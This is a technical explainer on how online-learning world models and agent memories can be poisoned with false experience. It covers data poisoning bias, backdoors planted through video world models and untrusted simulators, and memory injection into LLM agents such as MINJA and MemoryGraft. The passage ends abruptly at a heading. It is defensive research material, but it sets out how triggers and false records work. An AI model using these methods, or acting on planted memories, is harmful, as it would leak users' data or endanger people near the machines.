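# Protecting World Models from False Experience Injected During Online Learning

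## How a world model learns from new experience

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. An agent (a program that chooses actions for a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body) can use the model to compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. For example, a robot pushing a box into a corner can estimate where the box will end up if it pushes from the left or from the right, and choose the better push.

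Engineers usually train a world model before the agent is deployed, but conditions change afterward. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists changing wind, varying payloads, draining batteries and worn hardware among the reasons a robot rarely operates under one fixed set of dynamics. Online learning, which means training the model further on data from operation, lets the agent adapt to such changes, but the agent also learns from any false records that enter its logs. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback and updating as the last of six stages at which a system built around a world model can go wrong, and notes that corrupted evidence at that stage can make a failure persistent.

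### Records, residuals and the training loss

The *state* $s$ describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. The *action* $a$ is the command the agent issues. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ and may return a *reward* $r$, a number for how well the step served the task. One stored step $(s, a, r, s')$ is a *transition*, or record. The *buffer* stores the transitions the model learns from, and an *update* is one round of training the existing model on newly collected transitions.

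Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, write the model as $P_\psi$, where $\psi$ stands for its adjustable parameters (in a neural network, the weights). Given $n$ transitions, numbered $i = 1$ to $n$, training looks for the parameters that make the squared prediction error, added up over all the records, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\psi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| P_\psi(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \right\|^2$$

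The distance inside the sum, before squaring, is the *residual*, or how far the recorded next state is from the predicted one. Because of the square, a residual of 2 adds four times as much to the loss as a residual of 1. The formula has no term for whether the record is true, so it always treats the recorded $s'$ as the correct answer. A large residual can come from a poor model, a changed environment, a broken sensor or an attack, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the residual alone is not enough to identify the cause.

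Most current systems compute all this in a *latent space*. An encoder network turns the raw observation, often a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers $z$, and the model predicts the next $z$. Residuals are distances between these lists and have no direct physical unit, so an engineer cannot read a latent residual of 0.3 as 30 centimetres. Some models predict a probability distribution over next states. Their update follows the same logic but uses a likelihood instead of the squared error.

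### Two ways to use the predictions

An agent can plan with its model at the moment of action. TD-MPC2, the algorithm that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 continuous-control tasks, works like this at every decision:

1. The encoder turns the current state into a latent state $z_0$.
2. The planner samples many candidate action sequences of length $H$ from a bell-shaped distribution. A learned policy, meaning a function from states to actions, contributes some of them.
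3. The model rolls each sequence forward: it predicts $z_1$ from $z_0$ and the first action, $z_2$ from $z_1$ and the second action, and so on.
4. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted rewards $R$ plus a learned estimate $Q$ of everything that comes after the end of the sequence: $\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.
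5. The planner moves the sampling distribution towards the sequences with high scores, and repeats the search a fixed number of times.
6. The agent executes only the first action of the result, observes the new state and starts again.

Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop with a different score and no rewards. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and a pretrained image encoder with frozen weights turns it into a latent goal $z_g$. The planner then searches for the action sequence that minimises $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal.

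The other use of a world model is to train the agent on imagined experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presents DreamerV3, whose world model starts from states in the replay buffer and generates imagined trajectories with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. A critic network learns to estimate the return from each imagined state, and an actor network learns to choose actions that increase that return. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without search.

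This difference affects how long an error lasts. A planner consults the model at every decision, so correcting the model changes the planner's behaviour immediately, except for what its learned value estimate and policy have retained. An actor trained inside a faulty model stores the resulting errors in its own weights and keeps them until it trains again inside a better one. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that a policy can retain biases from imagined experience even if it never queries the model after deployment.

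### When the model learns

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both learn while they act. TD-MPC2 alternates between updating its model on data from the buffer and collecting new data by planning with the updated model. DreamerV3 trains its world model, critic and actor while the agent interacts with the environment. At the extreme, a system of this kind updates its model after every step. A new record can influence the model almost immediately, though it shares the buffer with many older records.

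Periodic fine-tuning is a slower way for a world model to learn. Hu and colleagues describe a pipeline in which a developer first trains the model on a large general dataset, then periodically adapts it with trajectories from a deployed robot, an edge device or a simulation client. Records wait in a local buffer until the next update, which leaves time to inspect them. But the batch is small and recent, so each record has more weight than it would in the original training set.

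With pooled learning, many machines send their data to one place, where the operator trains a shared model and distributes it. Each machine contributes only a small share of the data, but a fault in the shared model affects every machine that depends on it.

### What runs on real machines

The clearest examples on public roads come from comma.ai, which makes openpilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, from 2022, describe a new program that learns live how steering torque translates into sideways acceleration in each car. Averages for a car model had fit many individual cars poorly, because the relation also depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure and road quality. The program fits a line through recent pairs of torque and acceleration, and saves the values at the end of each route for use on the next. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* added a live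 estimate of steering delay. The previous release had run the estimator in shadow mode, computing values that the car did not use, and comma.ai switched it on after checking the data that came back.

These are world models only in a thin sense, since they are just a few numbers used to predict how a car responds to a command. According to the 2026 notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai also trained a large world model, with two billion parameters, on 2.5 million minutes of driving video from its users' fleet. It then trained a small driving policy inside that model and shipped the policy to customers. This is pooled learning used to make a commercial product, but the world model serves as a training simulator, and the notes do not describe cars retraining it on the road.

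Published evidence suggests that full neural world models that keep learning on the machine itself are still confined to the laboratory. The most complete demonstration is probably *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), which notes that learning-based robot controllers typically run with fixed parameters once deployed. Domberg and Schildbach trained DreamerV3 to drive in simulation, then moved it to a real one-tenth-scale model car. The program tracked the average residual of its predictions and the error of its reward predictions, and started fine-tuning whenever either moved more than three standard deviations from its running mean. On the real car, the residual jumped at once, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of fine-tuning, and the reward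 returned to its simulation level after roughly half an hour. Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the rear wheels. The car began to spin out in corners and the reward fell by about 20%. With further fine-tuning, the car settled into driving slightly slower.

In that experiment, Domberg and Schildbach kept all records from before the change out of the fine-tuning buffer, because the old records might reflect different dynamics. This is sensible for a car that has just lost its grip, but it means that the model adapts using only the newest data.

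Other groups have shown parts of the same idea. In *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), the Toyota Research Institute controlled a drifting production car using neural networks that learn a vehicle model online. *AdaWorldPolicy* (2026) uses the world model's prediction error to guide online adaptation in robot manipulation. In *WorldSample* (2026), a video world model reproduced held-out real footage better when it had seen both demonstrations and the robot's own online attempts than when it had seen only demonstrations. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) proposes continued training after deployment on both successful and failed attempts. Xing and colleagues flew a real quadrotor in changing wind. When a condition that the model already covers recurs, their controller recognises it and recovers in about one second, some five times faster than by re-fitting the model in flight.

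Much recent work avoids updating the model after its initial training. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a world model learns once from six hours of play data on a real robot arm and then stays frozen. Practice inside the frozen model improves the arm's performance by 20 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and the real arm is used only for evaluation. *PlayWorld* (2026) gives a practical reason for such designs, which is that reinforcement learning on physical robots is expensive, slow and limited by safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but still lists deployment reliability as an open problem. These sources suggest that the continual fine-tuning pipeline Hu and colleagues describe, which has working prototypes, is plausible in the near term but is not how most robots learn today.

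### Why small errors grow

A world model can be accurate one step ahead and poor ten steps ahead. In a rollout the model receives a real state only at the start, and after that each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics stretch any existing error by at most a factor $L$ per step. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then obeys

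$$e_{h+1} \le L\, e_h + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_H \le \varepsilon \,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 1 cm and a ten-step plan, the bound is 10 cm when $L = 1$, about 16 cm when $L = 1.1$ (a mildly unstable system), and about 6.5 cm when $L = 0.9$ (a system that damps disturbances). These are worst cases. Errors partly cancel if their directions are random, but not if they all point the same way.

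Replanning helps because the agent measures the real state after each action, which resets the accumulated error to zero. But the planner chooses each action based on the whole predicted sequence, so a distorted tenth step can still change what the agent does now. The search makes such errors more harmful because it looks for the sequence with the highest predicted score, and some sequences score highly only because the model is wrong about them. Wang and colleagues describe this tendency of optimisation to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

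### The agent chooses its own data

A world model that learns online influences its own training data, unlike one trained on a fixed dataset. The model shapes the agent's plan, the plan determines where the agent goes, and the agent records transitions only there. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a basic weakness of online world models, which are accurate only in the region that the current policy covers.

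The loop corrects some errors but can preserve those that keep the agent from collecting contrary evidence. If a delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that the left aisle is clear, the robot drives in, finds a shelf in the way and records it. If the model wrongly predicts that the left aisle is blocked, the robot goes right and collects no records from the left aisle, so nothing in the next update contradicts the mistake. Deliberate exploration, where the agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior, reduces the problem but lowers performance somewhat and sometimes makes the agent less safe. A buffer that holds only recent records makes the problem worse, because old evidence about the left aisle eventually drops out.

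### A cart on a track

A small example shows the arithmetic of updates. A cart stands on a straight track. Its state is its position $x$ in metres, and its only action is the command "move one metre". Each command moves the cart exactly 1.00 m.

The cart's world model has one parameter, the predicted displacement $m$, and predicts that the next position will be $x + m$. Each record $i$ in the buffer gives an observed displacement $d_i = x'_i - x_i$. At every update the cart takes the latest batch of 100 records and sets $m$ to their average:

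$$m = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} d_i$$

This is the simplest form of the squared-error loss above. The sum $\sum_i (d_i - m)^2$ is smallest where its derivative, $-2\sum_i (d_i - m)$, equals zero, which happens exactly when $m$ is the average of the $d_i$. The residual of a record is $|d_i - m|$. With an exact position sensor and 100 true records, every $d_i$ is 1.00 metre, so $m$ is also 1.00 metre and every residual is zero. For a plan of $k$ commands starting at $x$, the model predicts a final position of $x + km$.

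The cart example is simpler than a neural network in two ways. The cart's model keeps nothing from earlier batches, while a neural network starts each update from its old weights and so retains some of what it learned before. The cart's model also uses one parameter for the whole track, while a network can be accurate in one region and inaccurate in another.

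## What counts as false experience

False experience consists of transitions that an attacker has fabricated, altered, staged or selected so that a model learns the wrong dynamics. The definition depends on what the model learns and on the attacker's intent, because a record can be accurate in every field and still mislead. The data-poisoning attack by Hu and colleagues fits this definition directly. Several related attacks fit only in part and help show where its boundary lies.

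### Four forms

Suppose an attacker wants the cart's model to predict 1.20 m per command instead of the true 1.00 m.

A *fabricated* record describes an event that never happened. For example, the buffer may contain a trip from 5.00 m to 6.20 m on a night when the cart did not move. To add one, an attacker needs write access to the log, control of a simulator that feeds the log, or an account from which the operator accepts data, which every participant in pooled learning has.

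An *altered* record starts from a real event. The cart did go from 5.00 m to 6.00 m, but the attacker changes the next state to 6.20 m. The attacker can make this change in the stored log or at the sensor, before anything is recorded. Attackers can also alter other fields. In BadDreamer, an attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a rider to the opening frames of a video but keeps the original later frames, which do not contain that rider. A video world model trained on such pairs learns to leave a visible rider out of its forecast.

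A *staged* record is an accurate record of an event the attacker has manipulated. If the attacker shoves the cart at each command, the sensor and log correctly show that it travels 1.20 m. But the recorded state doesn't include the shoves, so the model attributes the extra 20 cm to the command. Staging requires only access to the surroundings. For example, someone who pulls a handcart full of phones down an empty street can make a shared traffic map show a jam. Wang and colleagues also describe a study of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, in which objects placed near a parked vehicle changed the motion that a driving system predicted for it. The attack targeted live predictions, but logs of the same scene would become false experience if an operator used them in an update.

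*Selected* records are also true, and nobody has staged the events they describe. Suppose rain has wetted half the track, where the wheels slip and each command moves the cart only 0.80 m. An attacker who withholds the records from the wet half can fill the next batch of 100 with dry ones. The model then predicts that ten commands on the wet half will move the cart 10 m, but it moves only 8 m. Someone with access to the log can delete the unwanted records, a contributor can choose not to upload them, and a person who assigns the cart's jobs can keep it on the dry half. Submitting one convenient record fifty times has much the same effect. Unlike the other forms, selection cannot push the cart's average to 1.20 m if no true trip was that long.

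An integrity check confirms that a record has not changed since a known device wrote it. Typically the device computes a digital signature, a number that depends on every bit of the record and on a secret key, and the operator verifies the signature before training. The protection this gives depends on where the attacker intervenes.

| Form | What is false | Access that is enough | Could an integrity check on the record reveal it? |
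|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The whole event | Log, simulator or contributor account | Yes, if the attacker has no valid key. No, if the attacker controls a legitimate account or simulator. |
| Altered | One or more fields, often the next state | Log, sensor or simulator | Yes, if the change came after signing. No, if the sensor or simulator supplied the false value. |
| Staged | Nothing in the record, which omits the cause | Environment | No |
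| Selected | Nothing in any one record, but the sample is unrepresentative | Log, contributor account or control of the agent's tasks | Not from a single record. Gaps in serial numbers can reveal deletions, but not a biased choice of tasks. |

The forms also differ in what they do to the training data as a whole. Let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the distribution of next states in ordinary operation, and $q(s' \mid s,a)$ the distribution in the batch. A flexible model that minimises squared error moves towards the average of $q$, whatever $p$ is. Fabrication and alteration let the attacker write part of $q$ directly. Staging replaces $p(s' \mid s,a)$ with $p(s' \mid s,a,c)$, where $c$ is a circumstance, such as the shove, that the state does not include. With selection, let $g(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the attacker lets a record through. Then

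$$q(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s,a,s')}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid s,a)\, g(s,a,u)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next states $u$. If $g$ depends only on the state and the action, it cancels and $q$ equals $p$. The model is then right wherever it has data and must guess elsewhere. (The cart's one-parameter model goes wrong even so.) If $g$ depends on the outcome, for instance because a contributor uploads only those skids from which the car recovered, $q$ itself is biased and collecting more data in the same way does not help.

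In a ranking of attacks, the kind of access each one needs matters at least as much as the share of records it must poison. Wang and colleagues point out that a poisoned fraction, a limit on pixel changes and a limit on queries constrain different resources, so they can't be used to compare attack strength on one scale. Poisoning 1% of the records may be harder for an attacker who must write to a protected buffer than poisoning 10% is for someone who contributes data.

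### Noise, change and honest mistakes

Sensor noise makes records inaccurate without anyone choosing the errors. If each recorded displacement of the cart is off by about 5 cm in a random direction, the average of 100 independent records is off by about half a centimetre. A miscalibrated sensor is worse because its errors all point the same way, so averaging does not remove them. An attacker's errors also point the same way, but the attacker picks the direction and can change it when the defender adds a check.

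Real changes in the environment produce true records that the model ought to learn, but staged records can look identical. The socks on Domberg and Schildbach's model car were a real change. If a prankster had put them on just before the fine-tuning and taken them off just after, the buffer would have held the same records and the model would have been wrong. The update would have been right if the prankster had left the socks on, however malicious the motive. Staging differs from real change in whether the condition lasts beyond the data collection, and the records alone do not contain that information.

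Logging errors can also produce false records. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter that replaces an agent's proposed action with a different one. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the executed action, a model of the physical dynamics learns to attribute that outcome to an action that was never executed. The same record is correct for a model meant to predict the agent and its filter together. Our definition of false experience excludes such errors because they are unintentional, but they do the same damage to the model. A team that confuses the two actions in its own logs will also have trouble noticing an attacker who swaps them on purpose.

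### Inputs that fool the model without teaching it

An attacker can mislead an agent at the moment of decision and leave its model untouched. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study an attacker who changes each pixel of the camera image by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, while the true state of the environment stays as it was. In their *state hallucination* attack, the attacker searches for an altered image $x_{adv}$, close to the real one, whose encoding resembles that of some other scene $x_{tgt}$:

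$$\min_{x_{adv}} D\big(E(x_{tgt}), E(x_{adv})\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x_{adv} - x_{real}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is a distance between latent states. The model's dynamics still work, but every prediction starts from the wrong latent state. The *dynamic shift* attack makes the model predict, for each action, the result of a different action, such as the opposite one.

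Rathbun and colleagues used r2Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3, to score two action sequences, one suited to the real scene and one to the hallucinated scene. Under attack, the sequence for the hallucinated scene scored higher in 90% of samples on a reaching task, 77% on a walking task and 63% on a pole-balancing task. After they fine-tuned the encoder to map altered images to the same latent state as their clean originals, the rates fell to 15%, 7% and 13%.

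Such an attack does not change the model's weights, so there is no update to undo. The robust encoder also addresses a different problem, because it removes small disturbances from images but does not protect against a record that pairs two clean images when the second never followed the first.

The distinction no longer holds when the agent stores what it sees, because a perturbed image saved to the buffer is a record altered through the sensor. Rathbun and colleagues also tried to use dynamic shift to corrupt a policy's training, but they describe the results as largely inconclusive. Other attacks need both a corrupted model and a later input. In TrojanWorld, for example, the attacker first compromises the world model, and a trigger at run time then activates it.

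### Safe video that generates dangerous data

Robot developers increasingly use world models to generate training data, because recordings of people steering robots are expensive. A text-conditioned world model takes some video frames and a written instruction, and generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A second network then infers the robot's actions from the video. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells recordings of people steering robots and wants its customers' robots to misbehave. The company may alter only the pixels. The recordings must look safe, and a robot that trains on them directly must work properly. The company also has full access to the world model's weights, which is realistic for models that anyone can download.

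In *prompt hijacking*, the attacker chooses a dangerous instruction, such as placing a bomb in a gift box, and computes the model's internal response to it. For a video model that generates by removing noise step by step, this response is the direction in which each step changes the picture. The attacker then makes 400 small adjustments to the colours of the input frames so that a safe instruction produces nearly the same response. When a customer supplies these frames with an instruction about a toy train, the model may generate a video of a robot packing the bomb.

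Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large video model, which they first fine-tuned on simulated kitchen tasks. They used nine objects that are dangerous if the robot mishandles them, including a gun, a metal grater and a cereal box near a stove. For each object and setting, they generated 20 videos and judged them by eye. The results below are averaged over the nine objects.

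| Camera position | Instruction | Average success | Range across objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | Vague | 42% | 5–100% |
| Unfamiliar to the model | Specific | 26% | 0–95% |
| Familiar | Vague | 15% | 0–50% |
| Familiar | Specific | 4% | 0–25% |

Without an attack, the model performed the dangerous action in about 1% of videos. The attack works best when the model is uncertain about the scene or the instruction. A customer can write specific instructions, but the seller decides where to place the camera. In many successful attacks, the dangerous object turned into the requested one on screen. For instance, a knife became a block of cheese in the gripper. Cosmos's safety filter did not block these videos or a plain request to pick up a handgun.

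Rathbun and colleagues showed that the generated data can be bad, but left open whether a robot would learn from it. They could not train a robot policy on the generated videos because the videos showed impossible grasps and the network that infers actions performed poorly on the new scenes. They also allowed relatively large colour changes.

For world models that take actions instead of text, researchers have demonstrated the full attack, from altered images to a compromised agent. In *transition hijacking*, the attacker alters a starting image so that the model predicts normally if the agent takes one target action and produces useless predictions if it takes any other. An agent that practises inside the model learns that only the target action gives useful results. The attacker also places a trigger object in these images. This creates a *backdoor* in the agent, which behaves normally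 until it sees the trigger and then takes the target action.

Rathbun and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, inside the DINO-WM model of Zhou and colleagues, on a simple navigation task. They corrupted 5% of the starting states and repeated training with five random seeds. When the trigger was present in the real simulator, the poisoned policies chose the target action far more often than clean policies and ran into a corner. Without the trigger, they performed as well as the clean ones. r2Dreamer was harder to attack because it generated believable scenes even from pure noise. Attacking it required an extra term aimed at the model's value estimate and a poisoning rate of 25%. With those changes, the average distance from the target action in triggered states fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on a pole-balancing task and from 1.41 to 0.51 on a reaching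 task.

This case fits the definition poorly because the world model learns nothing false. Its weights stay fixed, and the policy learns the wrong lesson. The seller's frames are altered records of real events, while the generated transitions are records of events that never took place, fabricated by the customer's own computer. If the customer signs its training data, the dangerous generated videos will carry a genuine signature from a trusted machine. An integrity check on the purchased recordings would also miss the tampering, because the seller altered them before signing them.

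### A simulator that swaps the agent's actions

Many agents practise in a simulator that somebody else wrote. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, present Daze, an attack by the simulator's developer. The simulator receives actions and returns states. It cannot see or change the rewards, which the victim computes separately. Daze works as follows:

1. On a small fraction of steps, 1% or less in the main experiments, the simulator adds a trigger to the state it returns. In the robot experiments this was a small plus-shaped object in view of the camera.
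2. If the agent responds with an action close to the attacker's target, the simulator removes the trigger and returns the same state without advancing. The agent loses nothing.
3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator discards the choice and executes random actions for several steps. The further the choice was from the target, the longer this lasts.
4. Control then returns to the agent.

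The attack needs no knowledge of the task, because acting at random is a bad idea in almost all of them. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent expects when it follows its policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q_\pi(s,a')$ the return if it first takes action $a'$, then for any sensible policy

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\big[Q_\pi(s,a')\big]$$

Losing control therefore costs reward, and the agent learns to give the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

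On three simulated control tasks, agents took the target action in 92% to 99% of triggered states, and on four Atari games in 98% to nearly 100%. Without the trigger, they performed about as well as clean agents. Showing the trigger more often did not make the attack stronger. On one task, doubling the share of triggered steps from 1% to 2% lowered the success rate from 92% to 86%. Lengthening the random episodes at the 1% setting raised the success rate from 40% to 96%. Rathbun and colleagues also moved the trained agents onto physical robots. One robot normally waited at a crossing for another to pass, but drove into it when a foam plus sign hung in view. A second robot, carrying a ball on a plate, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

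Although the victim in all these experiments was an agent without a world model, the records Daze produces would be false experience for a world model too. Each next state follows from the simulator's true physics, but the record pairs it with the action the agent chose instead of the random one the simulator executed. It is therefore an altered record whose false field is the action. A world model trained on enough of these records would probably predict that, when the plus sign is in sight, every action except the target action has unpredictable results. A planner using that model would then favour the target action for the same reason the agents did.

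The safety filter that Wang and colleagues describe creates the same mismatch by accident. On a physical robot, an engineer can check for it by comparing the commanded actions with the motor logs. In a simulator, the attacker supplies both records and can sign both, so the engineer has to replay the same states and actions in a second simulator or read the code. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for this reason, though they concede that inspection can fail. Developers add random disturbances to simulators to make agents robust, and these can conceal Daze.

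### Planted memories in language-model agents

Some agents built on language models keep written records of past tasks. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and places them in the model's prompt as examples to follow. A planted record then works like false experience, although the model's weights don't change.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, the best-documented attack. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B. The agent reasons accordingly and stores the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with a shorter remark each time,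 and the agent repeats the false reasoning because it now retrieves its own earlier records. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. A later user who asks about A gets B's data.

Across four datasets, three kinds of agent stored the false reasoning for an average of 98.2% of the attack queries and later reproduced it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for a shopping agent. These memories were small, though. For the hospital and shopping agents, the memory began with at most four records, and Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones. In a further test on the same hospital records, raising the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31%. The shopping agent's rate hardly changed. The agents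 ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have since been replaced by much newer models, so the exact rates may not hold today.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant false successes in an agent's memory through a document. The agent reads a file that looks like project documentation and runs the code in it, which writes a new memory with 100 honest records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records were only 9% of the memory but 48% (23 of 48) of the records the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests. The attacker had worded them to resemble common requests, and retrieval returns only the closest matches. The experiment measured retrieval, so it does not show how often the agent would have followed the bad advice.

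As a defence, Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after a task succeeds and ignore records without a valid signature. This should block records that enter the memory directly from a document. It would probably not stop MINJA, where the agent itself produces the false record during normal work. Checking for success first does not help much if the user judges success, because in MINJA the user is the attacker.

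It is doubtful that such a memory is a world model. Wang and colleagues require a world model to predict the consequences of actions, and they explicitly exclude external databases of language-agent records from their definition of a model's memory. Most of the records in these two studies are worked examples that the agent imitates. The patient record is closer to a false belief about where data is stored than to a false law about what an action does. The shopping agent's memory comes closest to a world model because it contains sequences of actions and the environment's responses, which a language model could use to predict what a click will do.

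The comparison helps explain how false experience gets in, but it is a poor basis for estimating the effect. A neural world model does not retrieve individual records, so the jump from 9% to 48% does not apply to it. Recovery also differs. An operator who finds a planted record can delete it so that it never appears in a prompt again, although any records the agent wrote while following it remain. Deleting a false transition from a world model's buffer keeps it out of later updates but does not undo the changes it has already caused in the weights.

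## How a small share of false records changes the agent's plans

Suppose an attacker gets ten false records into the cart's latest batch of 100. Each of the ten gives a displacement of 0.80 m, while the other ninety correctly give 1.00 m. The update then sets

$$m = \frac{90 \times 1.00 + 10 \times 0.80}{100} = 0.98 \text{ m}$$

The cart still moves 1.00 m per command, 2 cm further than the model predicts. If someone tells it to go 9.80 m down the track and it does not measure its position on the way, it issues ten commands and stops at 10.00 m, 20 cm too far.

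### The bias rule

Let $p$ be the poisoned share, $d$ the average displacement in the true records and $d + \Delta$ the average in the false ones. $\Delta$ is the *shift*, or how far the attacker has moved the false records from the truth. The cart's estimate is then

$$m = (1-p)\,d + p\,(d + \Delta) = d + p\,\Delta$$

The bias, a steady error in one direction, equals the poisoned share times the shift. In the example it is 0.1 × (−0.20 m) = −0.02 m.

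The formula sets no limit on the damage from a single record. If one record among 100 shows the cart rolling backwards by 1.00 m, its shift is −2.00 m and the estimate is again 0.98 m. An engineer would probably notice that record, so in practice inspection limits the attacker. If no false record can differ from the truth by more than $c$ without someone noticing, the bias cannot exceed $pc$, and the attacker needs a larger share of false records to do more harm.

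Random sensor error makes small shifts hard to detect. If 10% of records are false and the attacker shifts each of them by 5 cm, the average is biased by 0.5 cm. With 5 cm of sensor noise, the random error in an average of 100 records is also 0.5 cm. Over 5,000 records the random error shrinks to 0.07 cm, but the bias stays at 0.5 cm as long as the share of false records stays the same.

For a flexible neural network, which can fit a different average in each region of states and actions, the rule holds locally:

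$$\text{bias}(s,a) = p(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the poisoned share of the records near $(s,a)$, which can be much higher than the poisoned share of the whole buffer. Suppose only ten of the cart's 100 records come from the last metre before a loading dock, and the attacker alters all ten. The overall share is 10%, but the local share is 100%, so a flexible model will predict 0.80 m per command near the dock, where precision matters most.

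### From a wrong prediction to a wrong plan

A planner compares options, so a biased model does no harm until the bias changes which option scores best. Suppose the cart has to get as close as possible to the edge of the dock, 9.90 m away, without going over. With the correct model, it issues nine commands and stops at 9.00 m. With $m$ = 0.98 m, the model predicts that ten commands lead to 9.80 m, which is closer to the edge and appears safe, so the cart issues ten commands and drives off. The plan changes only when $m$ falls below 0.99 m. With $m$ = 0.995 m, the model would predict 9.95 m for ten commands, and the cart would still stop after nine.

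The cart would stop in time if it measured its position and replanned after every move. After nine commands it would measure 9.00 m, predict 9.98 m for the next move and stop. To defeat this, the attacker would have to push $m$ below 0.90 m. At a share of 10%, the false records would need a shift of more than a metre, so they would show the cart standing still or rolling backwards.

The same reasoning applies to any two plans. If the better plan truly scores $g$ points more than the worse one, the attacker has to change the predicted difference by more than $g$ to reverse the agent's choice. Close decisions therefore take only a small change to reverse, and an attacker who cares only about lowering performance can look for them.

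### Earlier attacks on agents that learn

Researchers worked out this relation for simpler learners before anyone attacked a neural world model. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a learner that estimates the dynamics and the rewards from a fixed set of records, then computes the best policy for its estimates. Their attacker picks a target policy and changes the recorded rewards as little as possible, so that the target policy comes out best by a chosen margin. For a learner with a finite number of states and actions, they proved that this is possible for every target policy. The price depends on the gap $G$, which is how far the target policy falls short of the best one in the clean estimate, plus the margin. If the attacker wants to keep the largest single change small, that change lies between

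$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,G \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,G$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In one test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 records to drive to the centre of a map. After reward changes that amounted to less than 1% of the recorded rewards (0.73 against 112.94, measured as the length of the two lists of numbers), it drove close to a different point chosen by the attacker.

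That attacker does not change the next states, so the learner's model of the dynamics stays correct. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) also lets the attacker change the transitions, and finds this harder. For example, if every state gives the same reward, all policies receive the same reward however the attacker changes the transitions. When an attack is possible, the paper's method leaves the results of the target policy's actions unchanged and makes the other actions more likely to lead to a bad state. In a four-state test environment, changing the transitions stopped working once the required margin exceeded 0.85, while changing the rewards always worked.

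Rakhsha and colleagues also tested an agent that learns while it acts, and found that the attacker's average amount of tampering per step fell towards zero. The agent soon stops trying the actions that the attacker has spoiled, so the attacker rarely needs to interfere. In the same way, a delivery robot that wrongly predicts an aisle is blocked doesn't go back to check it. However, the method requires full knowledge of the true dynamics, and the largest environment in the timing tests had only 100 states.

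Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how an attacker should act when records arrive one at a time and the future ones are unknown. They treat the attack as a control problem in which the victim's weights $\theta_t$ are the thing to steer and the victim's learning rule plays the part of the physics. At each step the attacker sees the true record $z_t$, may replace it with $a_t$, and pays

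$$\lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term is large when the victim's model is far from what the attacker wants, and the second grows with the size of the alteration. The weight $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The attacker estimates future records from those already seen, then chooses each alteration by model predictive control, the method TD-MPC2 uses to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on supervised and unsupervised learning tasks, not on agents with world models.

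Suppose the cart learns from each record as it arrives, by moving $m$ one hundredth of the way towards the newest displacement. When $m$ is 0.98 m, a true record raises it by 0.0002 m and a false record of 0.80 m lowers it by 0.0018 m. One false record therefore balances nine true ones, so the attacker must keep 10% of the records false to hold the estimate at 0.98 m, as the bias rule predicts. If the attacker stops, the error halves about every 69 records.

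### What the SWAAP attacker knows and may change

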